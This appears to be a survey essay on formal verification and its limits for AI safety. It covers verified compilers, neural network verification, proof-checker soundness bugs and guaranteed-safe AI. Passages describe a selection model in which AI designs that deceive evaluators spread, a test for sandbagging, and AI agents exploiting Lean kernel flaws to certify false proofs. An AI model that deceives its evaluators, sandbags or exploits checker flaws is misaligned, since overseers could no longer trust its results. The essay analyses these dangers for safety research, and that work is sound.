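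The project had to turn a function defined in a proof assistant into a program that a computer can run. People usually rely on an unverified translator for this, although the function and the program can have very different definitions even when they look alike. *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from HOL* (Myreen and Owens, 2012) describes a translator that produces a proof along with each program. Researchers later used the same method to create a running proof checker, and proved that every theorem it outputs follows from the rules of its logic. A line of successors that all depend on one checker would need a similar proof about that checker.

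Verified self-compilation prevents an attack that Ken Thompson described in 1984. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a backdoor when compiling one important program, and inserts the alteration itself when compiling any new version of the compiler. The attacker then restores the compiler's original source code. Every compiler built with the altered one still contains the alteration, and nobody can find it by reading the source. The correctness theorem rules this out because the compiled program would do something its source does not.

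Compiling the same source repeatedly brings no lasting improvement. A new version of the source might bring one, but it needs its own correctness proof. As another route, Chlipala proposes the research problem of building a verified compiler that searches in parallel through many possible translations of each program, including the compiler itself. A faster version could search more in the same time and might find an even faster one.

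The induction preserves a property but can't add one that the specification omits. If the theorem covers outputs but not timing, the thousandth generation will still give correct outputs but may leak secrets through its timing. If a shopping agent's source code makes it spend its full limit on things its owner doesn't need, a correct compiler will preserve that behavior.

Proofs have a large advantage over tests when systems design their successors over many generations. If each generation independently has a 99% chance of keeping a property, the property has a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. Sound proofs prevent this gradual loss, but a mistake in the shared specification affects every generation.

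A measured score can also rise at every step while real performance falls. Moser and colleagues construct a line of programs in which each solves one more task within a time limit than its parent, but fewer tasks overall. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved more slowly | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
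| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A certificate that the timed score improved would be valid for every update. No program in the sequence tries to cheat on the test that each update must pass. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal this loss but not losses unrelated to time.

### Does safety survive a rewrite?

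Gumbau Mezquita argues that nobody can permanently certify a line of systems while the systems keep changing what they do. He represents self-modification by a rule Φ that turns each program into its successor, and requires that programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike. The rule must also make at least one safe program unsafe. He counts a program that never outputs anything as unsafe, and its successor must be unsafe too.

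He proves that, for any such rule, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it and its successor have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status under Φ.

That theorem is correct, but a developer who already knows that the present system is safe wants to know whether the next one will be. Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can answer this question either, but his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ turns every program into one that can give an output only for the input 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is right about the successor of every safe program. The undecidable question in the example is whether the present program is safe, and the developer already knows that it is.

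The claim does hold for some other rules. Suppose a harmless agent's first reply contains the text of a program M, and its successor overspends if and only if M finishes. Predicting whether the successor will overspend for every M would then solve the halting problem.

A line that requires proofs doesn't depend on such predictions. It replaces Φ with the rule

next(x) = Φ(x) if the checker accepts a proof that Φ(x) is safe, and x otherwise.

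If the checker is sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so the theorem doesn't apply to the rule. The agent with M in its first reply may have to stay as it is, because nobody can find the proof.

A sound checker guarantees the property for every successor it accepts, but there is no guarantee that a good successor will have a proof. Gumbau Mezquita overstates the problem in objecting that this repeated certification has no general guarantee of correctness.

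He also concludes that lasting certification is possible only after a system stops changing what it computes. But if each new shopping agent compared prices in one more shop than the one before, and all of them used the same verified limit check, the same proof about the limit would cover them all.

In his view, adding a more capable AI system as supervisor wouldn't help, because it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. This is a reasonable objection to having AI systems judge one another by their behaviour. A proof checker avoids this regress because it can be small and never change. His warning about timing still applies, because a new version that starts running before the check has finished acts without a certificate in the meantime. The old version therefore has to wait for the check to finish before starting the new one.

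### Selection among systems that design each other

Proofs can ensure that every generation keeps a stated property, but selection still affects any traits the specification leaves open. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what happens to those traits.

Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, so the standard models let a population move back and forth among a fixed set of genotypes. An AI system might design a successor quite unlike itself. Harris therefore arranges the possible designs in an infinite tree that runs only forwards, with each program's possible successors as its branches. Program m produces successor n with probability Q(n,m), which depends on how m works. People control m's fitness f(m), the computing resources they give to its descendants. If y(m,t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

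y(n,t+1) = Σ Q(n,m) f(m) y(m,t), summed over all programs m.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows in each generation. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s), when that limit exists. Suppose one program has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first line has grown by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 1,024. If the two lines started at the same size, the second makes up 99.6% of the population. It has the higher exponent, 2 compared with 1, even though its first program had the lower fitness.

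Fitness need not rise in the tree, because each program might have only one possible successor, slightly worse than itself. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed chance η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. This keeps good designs from disappearing. Developers could arrange something similar by keeping old versions in use. In the long run, locked copies make up almost the whole population, so the search the theorem describes mostly settles on good designs instead of continuing to invent them.

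### What selection does to values

Harris then assumes that fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and that the two traits evolve independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both contributions approach their highest reachable levels.

A small case shows how quickly this can happen. Take locked copies of two equally capable designs. Capability gives each a fitness of 2, and one gains another 0.5 by deceiving its evaluators. If the deceptive design starts as 1% of the population, its share after t generations is

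2.5^t / (2.5^t + 99 × 2^t).

The deceptive design's share is 9% after ten generations, 47% after 20 and 99% after 40. A less capable deceptive design, with a total fitness of 1 + 0.5, would die out against the honest one. Deception can therefore spread even if it adds less fitness than capability does, as long as the deceptive design is as capable as the honest one.

The assumption that deception always adds to fitness is strong, since evaluators sometimes notice it. Suppose they catch each deceptive system with probability q per generation and allow those they catch no descendants. A deceptive system's expected fitness is then 2.5(1 − q), which falls below 2 once q exceeds 0.2. This design would therefore die out if evaluators caught more than a fifth of the deceptive systems in every generation. But selection would also favour whichever deceptive designs were hardest to catch.

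Harris models usefulness to people, which he calls utility, separately from fitness. If the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness, the population's expected utility approaches the average for systems at maximal fitness. That average could be high or low, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting systems will be useful to people.

Even this result fails if there is no limit to how much harm a system can do. Suppose a fraction 1/2^t of the systems in generation t have a serious defect, and each of these does 4^t units of harm because later systems are more powerful. Every other system has a utility of 1. By the tenth generation, fewer than one system in a thousand is defective, and average fitness can be very close to its maximum. But average utility is about −1,023, and it becomes roughly twice as negative with each generation.

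Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. In the small case above, deceiving people would then add nothing to fitness. This would remove a real danger, but the deceptive design would stay at 1%. Harris accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the criteria. Automated tests can even produce something very like deception. Ofria's organisms, for example, evolved to stop copying themselves in a test environment.

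A criterion also has no direct effect on aims it doesn't measure. Suppose 30% of the best-scoring designs have aims that people would reject, and these designs score exactly as well as the rest. In Harris's model, their share stays at 30% however long the search runs. If those aims raise the score even slightly, for example because they lead a system to get more computing power, the share grows. A 1% advantage in fitness takes it from 30% to 89% in 300 generations. Requiring a proof of some stated property would eliminate designs that lack one, whatever their score. But if both groups can supply the proof, their shares change just as they would without the requirement.

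## What has been proved about neural networks

Worst-case theorems don't establish how well verifiers work on the networks people train in practice. Most systems found by automated search today are built around such networks. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents are software around a language model, and Disco57 is a set of learned weights.

### Following a range of inputs through a network

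A test runs a network on one input. Bound propagation, which Agarwal applied to a small network, instead takes a whole range of inputs and works out the lowest and highest value that each node could have. Consider a network with one input x and two ReLU nodes,

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x),

whose output is y = a + b. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1. Then −x also lies between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. These few steps cover infinitely many inputs, and they prove that y never exceeds 3.

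The largest possible value of y is 1, because a and b are never positive at the same time. The method doesn't prove even that y never exceeds 1.5, because it replaces each node with a separate range and so loses the relationship between a and b. It is therefore sound but incomplete. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

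Splitting the problem into cases gives a tighter bound. If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and a is between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the same holds with a and b exchanged. Together the two cases prove that y never exceeds 1, which is the exact bound.

One cut was enough here because both nodes depend only on x. In general, a verifier may have to split every node whose input could be either positive or negative, and each split doubles the number of cases. Cutting up the inputs has the same problem. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image gives about 10^925. Over a small enough range of inputs, most nodes need no splitting, which is one reason so many proofs concern tiny changes to a single image.

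A verifier can also avoid splits by using straight lines as bounds. If z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when we add these bounds, so y is at most 1. The bounds are rarely this tight in larger networks, so the best verifiers combine straight lines with splitting.

### From days to two minutes

In 2017, Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a verifier that saved time by splitting a node into cases only when necessary. They tried it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had 116 seconds to check each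 of 186 claims about these networks. Three verifiers settled every claim, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

The competition has run every year since 2020. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 verifiers and 24 main benchmarks. Each question has a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier can report that the property always holds or supply an input that violates it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on five of the benchmarks.

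| Networks | Parameters (learned numbers) | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
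| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image don't change its label | 18 of 18 |

The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which questions people chose. Nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers. For the vision transformers, the proposers left out images for which a simple method gave a proof or an attack found a counterexample. The table also suggests that size is not the main difficulty, since α,β-CROWN settled every question about VGG16 but only 62% of those about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller.

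Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The organisers had no direct way to check them. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that reports "always holds" doesn't have to supply a proof, and its result stands unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94. Even α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark whose makers had hidden counterexamples in the networks.

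To accept most of these results, a sceptical stranger would therefore have to trust the whole verifier, whereas Chlipala wants certificates that the stranger could recheck. Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but real networks round their numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require checkable proofs, and several groups are working on ways to produce them.

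AI is already making verifiers easier to build. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck finished second, settling 3,108 questions without a penalty.

### The distance to language models

The largest open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the table. Those transformers have two or three layers because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. They label about 60% of images correctly.

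The output of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions, is hard to bound because attention multiplies uncertain numbers and adds up the products. If every number lies between −1 and 1, an analysis that tracks only ranges can prove only that a sum of 1,000 products lies between −1,000 and 1,000, even if the real sum is always close to zero. *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (gelisam, 2026) reports that attention layers make the ranges too wide to be useful. Its author, a programmer who has built small verifiers, plans to try a different analysis for attention.

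Researchers are trying several ways to close this gap. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies to verification the techniques that developers use to train large models across many processors. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating transformers to weighted automata, simpler machines that read a text one symbol at a time and assign it a score. Mathematicians know much more about analysing these machines.

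*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for a weaker guarantee, an upper limit on how often a model produces unsafe output. The simplest version requires only sampling. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no unsafe output, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. That would still allow up to about 3,000 unsafe outputs in a billion prompts. The limit holds only if real prompts resemble the sampled ones, and someone trying to misuse a model will choose unusual prompts.

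### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its job. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers have about 8,300 parameters each and are right 99.92% of the time on average. Running a transformer on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, and takes about 2^47 (10^14) operations.

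The weights implement a simple method. The transformer gives any number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, then copies what it attends to. For the input 3, 9, 5, 7, it gives the 9 about 12 times as much attention as the 7, and outputs 9.

One of the proofs uses the fact that attention averages over its inputs. If the transformer is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on 3, 9, 5, 7. The simpler inputs keep the largest number (9), the last number (7), and at most one other number from the original, as in 9, 3, 3, 7 or 9, 5, 5, 7. The verifier therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, assuming the worst-case order. This takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% on average.

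Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter still, but guaranteed less. One needed about 2^21 operations and guaranteed only 70% accuracy. The transformers' actual accuracy was the same, but the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to allow for the most damage these could do. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a transformer separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If so, the problem will probably get worse in networks with more layers.

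*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more faithful explanation should allow a tighter guarantee or a shorter proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead tries to certify the explanations. Researchers often discover how part of a network works by studying a single input, and this method tests whether the finding holds for a range of similar inputs. Choosing the range is difficult. In BERT-tiny, a language model with about four million parameters, two attention components looked the same when the range allowed equal changes in every direction, but different when it followed actual paraphrases of a sentence.

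To use compact proofs on a large language model, someone would first have to explain how the model works. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully understanding its models' mechanisms to detecting and explaining misbehaviour in current models. One reason is that present-day safety work increasingly needs the team's methods. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read a model's output may miss more problems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

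*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses more encouraging evidence from the company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The model would be much easier to describe without those activations. But the 2.9% is an average, and a proof would still have to limit what the removed activations could do on the worst input.

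### Stable outputs and shared values

People most often prove robustness, meaning that a small change to an input doesn't change the output. For the vision transformers, "small" means that each colour value changes by at most one step on a scale of 255. Robustness is useful because attackers can fool many classifiers with changes too slight for people to see. But a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is also perfectly robust, as is a language model that tells the same lie however the user words the question.

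Proofs about controllers cover more of what a system does over time. For the drone controller in the table, a verifier checks a condition that helps show that the drone will settle into a stable state. The proof needs a world model, which here is a small neural network trained to imitate a drone moving in two dimensions. The result may not hold for a real drone if the imitation is poor, and it doesn't establish whether anyone should fly a drone in a given place.

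The sentence classifiers come closer to a question about values. One of them detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not. The researchers reworded each question in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then tried to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing all versions of a question. Across this classifier and a similar one for medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662.

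Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, because a box also contains points between the real sentences. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box or errors by the language model that produced the numbers. It also doesn't cover what the chatbot does next, so a chatbot could recognise the question every time and still claim to be human.

gelisam tried to verify something closer to honesty in a toy network that adds numbers. The aim was to detect sandbagging, in which a system deliberately does badly on tests to hide what it can do. gelisam calls the network honest if it makes at least one mistake in every context, whether testing or deployment, because a sandbagging network would presumably make none once deployed. The verifier looks for a sum that the network gets wrong in every context, and if it finds one, the network meets the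 definition.

The verifier is sound, but the definition of sandbagging has a loophole. A network could get half its sums wrong in tests and only one wrong in deployment. If it also got that one wrong in every test, it would pass while hiding nearly all of its ability. Closing the loophole would require deciding how large a difference between tests and deployment counts as sandbagging.

None of these proofs establishes which goal a network has learned to pursue. A verifier might prove that the CoinRun agent keeps running to the right despite small changes to the screen image. That could be true whether the agent had learned to reach the coin or the end of the level.

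### Verifying the software around the network

One way to avoid these difficulties is to verify the ordinary software that controls what the network can do, instead of the network itself. For example, a proof might cover the program that enforces a shopping agent's credit limit. Such a proof holds whatever the network outputs, so the network's size doesn't matter. Some plans go further and require an agent to supply a proof for each action.

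This suits searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because they rewrite only ordinary code. But most of an agent's decisions come from the language model, and the proof covers only those whose effects the surrounding code can restrict. The surrounding code would probably need another neural network to check whether advice is honest, for example.

That second network could be small enough to verify. The paper on sentence classifiers suggests using verified classifiers to filter what reaches a larger system. But the proofs so far cover only small regions around known examples, so an unfamiliar kind of dangerous request could still get through.

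### Networks trained to be provable

The other approach is to search for networks that are easy to verify. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on a set of examples, and certified training also reduces the worst error that bound propagation can't rule out. In the two-node network, if the output must stay below 1.5, the simple upper bound of 2 is 0.5 too high, and training could adjust the weights until the bound falls below 1.5.

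This gives a search a number showing how far a candidate is from having a proof, which a proof checker doesn't provide. The search can then favour candidates that come closer. Training a network until the verifier happens to accept it is less promising. gelisam found that this didn't work and had to change the training method.

Ladner and colleagues report how well some of the best provable image classifiers do. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds. In the table, "provably correct" means α,β-CROWN proved that the network gives the right label after any change to the picture of the permitted size.

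| Images | Permitted change per colour value | Network | Correct | Provably correct | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 step | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Networks with provable guarantees are much less accurate, even on this easy task, and their accuracy falls quickly as the guarantee gets stronger. They label 83.5% of unaltered pictures correctly when the guarantee covers changes of two steps, and 57.2% when it covers changes of eight.

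The wider network labels more pictures correctly than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN could prove less about it, partly because more of the attempts ran out of time. Those 1,433 unfinished attempts alone took about 400 hours of computing. Checking thousands of candidates this thoroughly would make a search very slow, although it could save time by checking only a sample of the pictures.

Provable designs do much better on narrow control tasks. The competition included controllers with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for nine common tasks, and verifiers had to determine whether the controllers' safety conditions hold in every state the system might be in. The best verifiers answered all 12 questions, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. But nobody has trained a provable network that can write code or hold a conversation as well as an ordinary language model.

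In theory, provable networks don't have to be less capable. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes an extension of a classic theorem about what neural networks can represent. For any function that an ordinary network can approximate, there is a network that approximates it and that simple bound propagation can analyse accurately. But the known construction probably makes this network exponentially large.

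Two networks can also compute the same function and differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. One of the competition's benchmarks uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that every output stays the same but proofs become harder. A search could in principle look for the version of a capable network that is easiest to verify. But it would first have to find a capable network with a version that can be verified, and for language models nobody knows whether one of practical size exists.

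## The record of verified software and of plans for guaranteed AI

People have been verifying ordinary software, though not neural networks, long enough to see how the results hold up. Some verified programs are more than fifteen years old, so attackers, testers and users have had time to look for mistakes.

### Verified code under attack

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each one can reach. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and exposed 144 bugs in the C code that testing had missed.

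DARPA, the US defence research agency, then ran a programme called HACMS, which put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles and hired people to attack them. Ammann notes that the components held up under sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter. The attackers there started with control of the software for an onboard camera. They could crash it but couldn't get from there to the flight controls. A shopping agent's credit limit needs the same kind of barrier, one that holds even if the program it confines is hostile.

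In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a similar test of compilers. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and compared the results from different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's bugs were in unverified parts, such as the front end that reads the C source. After its developer fixed these, the team found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. All the other compilers had bugs in their optimising stages, which are verified in CompCert.

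A proof may find little new if tests are already thorough. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no unknown memory-safety flaws in the basic code that comes with the Rust language, though it did find mistakes in the safety documentation and some instructions that gave wrong results. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a more serious bug in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. A function that returns its output in pieces overwrote some correct bytes and left gaps elsewhere when a call started partway through an eight-byte block. SymCrypt's team independently found the same bug by comparing implementations. A proof is still valuable when an attacker or an automated search is looking for the inputs that the tests missed.

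Software verification is getting much cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified a widely used elliptic-curve library in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's developers had needed three people and five months. People still had to write the contracts that state what each public function should do.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

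In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Such systems run on several computers and must stay consistent when machines fail or messages are lost. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

| Kind of failure | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
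| False assumption about the surroundings | 11 | The network delivered a message twice, which made the stored data inconsistent |
| Wrong specification | 3 | The specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Error in the tools | 2 | The build tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most of the bugs were in a thin layer of unverified code, assumed correct in the proofs, that connected the verified part to the network and the disk.

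### False assumptions about the surroundings

HACL*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, has a similar history. Bhargavan (2026) reports in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the library's verified source generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, which come with about 1,800 lines of unverified C, or about 1% as much. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code for processors that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order.

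*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two libraries from Bhargavan's company, including libcrux. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these, another mistake about byte order, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Part of Kobeissi's complaint is that users who hear that a library is verified may not know which parts the proofs cover.

The software that a verified program runs on can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. The program wrote outside its own memory because of a bug in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

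A verified credit limit could fail in the same way. The proof might cover the program that adds up orders, while an unverified component reads a German price of 1.000 euros as one euro.

### Specifications that left something out

The zlib test also found an input that could make the program unusable. No proof had failed, because the specification didn't cover this danger.

Timing is the most persistent omission from proofs about software. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved in 2013 that it stops one program from reading another's data, but the proof leaves out timing. A program can sometimes infer what another is doing from how long its own memory accesses take, because both share the processor's cache. Some of the same researchers later measured how much information leaked this way on real processors.

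Another timing leak, called KyberSlash, affected several implementations of Kyber, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. The code divided a secret number by a constant, and on some processors division takes longer for some numbers than for others. Bhargavan reports in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that his team found the flaw while verifying its own version of Kyber, using a separate check that forbids operations such as division on secrets. But that check covers only the source code, and a compiler can introduce timing leaks. The team does not claim that the compiled program is free of them, and CryptoProver's certificates don't cover timing.

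Some specifications are wrong. Four of the thirteen vulnerabilities Kobeissi reported were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a missing mathematical step. A few months earlier, Bhargavan had written that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. These errors don't necessarily contradict Bhargavan's statement, because a program can be right when its specification is wrong, although the proof then doesn't establish what users think it does.

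### False proofs that passed the checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof and listed no extra assumptions. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it.

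The disproof was false. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a flaw in how Lean's proof checker handled certain definitions, and showed that the flaw could be used to prove anything, even that 0 = 1. The Lean team's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that Kumar had help from AI and that the team had a fix within an hour of the report. Lean (2026) explains that nanoda didn't have this flaw. Kumar's file also exploited a different flaw in nanoda.

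More flaws turned up within weeks. Lean's developers had already fixed one on 22 July that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, they fixed several others, including one that OpenAI's internal models had found. That flaw arose because Lean's checker stored which expressions it had found equal and combined those results, so it could accept an equality that it would have rejected if it had checked it directly. An OpenAI agent used the flaw to write two different proofs of a false statement. nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the August flaws.

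Proof assistants other than Lean have such problems too. Red Hat records a flaw in Rocq that let someone define a number equal to its own successor and use it to prove anything.

A false theorem can also be accepted without any flaw in the proof checker. Lean lets users save time by trusting the result of compiled code, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where that code was wrong. When extracting a piece of text at an extremely distant position, the code returned the whole text, although by Lean's definition the result is empty. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean lists trust in the compiled code as an extra assumption, so a careful reader would notice it.

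An honest author is very unlikely to trigger any of these flaws by accident. Kumar's exploit required a carefully engineered match between two of the checker's internal codes. An automated search is more dangerous because it keeps any candidate that passes the check, as GenProg kept the one that deleted its target file. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

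Using several independent checkers is safer than using one, but two checkers wrongly accepted Kumar's file. The flaws are also a problem for Chlipala's plan to keep the same checker for a whole line of successors. If people discovered a flaw later, they would have to replace the checker and recheck every certificate, and a successor with an invalid certificate might already be running.

### Guarantees about the physical world

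All of these proofs concern what happens inside a computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. Their approach combines a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would include other vehicles, pedestrians and the weather, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. Monitors in the car would check that conditions still matched the world model and switch to a simpler backup system if they didn't. The certificate could be a proof that the car never breaks a rule, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

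Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or that have been proved to agree with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none to a complete statement of everything humans might want. Verifiers range from no guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. A system can combine a strong model of its own sensors with a weaker one of the people around it.

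They admit that a world model may be wrong, and suggest including this in the guarantee. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A guarantee for a system that runs for years would need an extremely accurate world model, or one whose errors rarely matter.

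Proponents of guaranteed AI cite bridges in support of their approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for mathematical models but a weaker one for proofs, because engineers achieved most of that improvement with calculations and safety margins.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro make a stronger claim. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says they want the laws of physics to make harm impossible, since even a superintelligent system can't break those laws. An AI system would write both the tool people want and a proof that it is safe, and people would need to trust only a short proof checker. If the tool had to be a neural network, another AI system would extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark's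 group did this for a small network that adds binary numbers, then proved that the program adds correctly for numbers of any size. The proof is a real success, but it covers a task that already had an agreed definition.

### The critics and the replies

The best-known critics of these plans are Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on random inputs and has about a million users. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers both critics.

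Dickson mainly objects that a proof covers only a simplified model of the world. The Perseverance rover's engineers had proofs about its landing software, but no proof that the rover would land safely on Mars. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate. Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. It might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is always true, a proof can safely rely on it without the complete data about starting conditions that Dickson thinks is unobtainable.

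Ammann is right that exactness isn't necessary, but the limit has to be tight enough to be useful. If a machine fails at 60 degrees, a model that guarantees only a temperature below 500 is correct but doesn't show whether the machine will fail. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under the reply, calls the claim that such useful limits are feasible "risible". That seems too strong for well-understood equipment but about right for human behaviour. Ammann partly agrees, and does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do.

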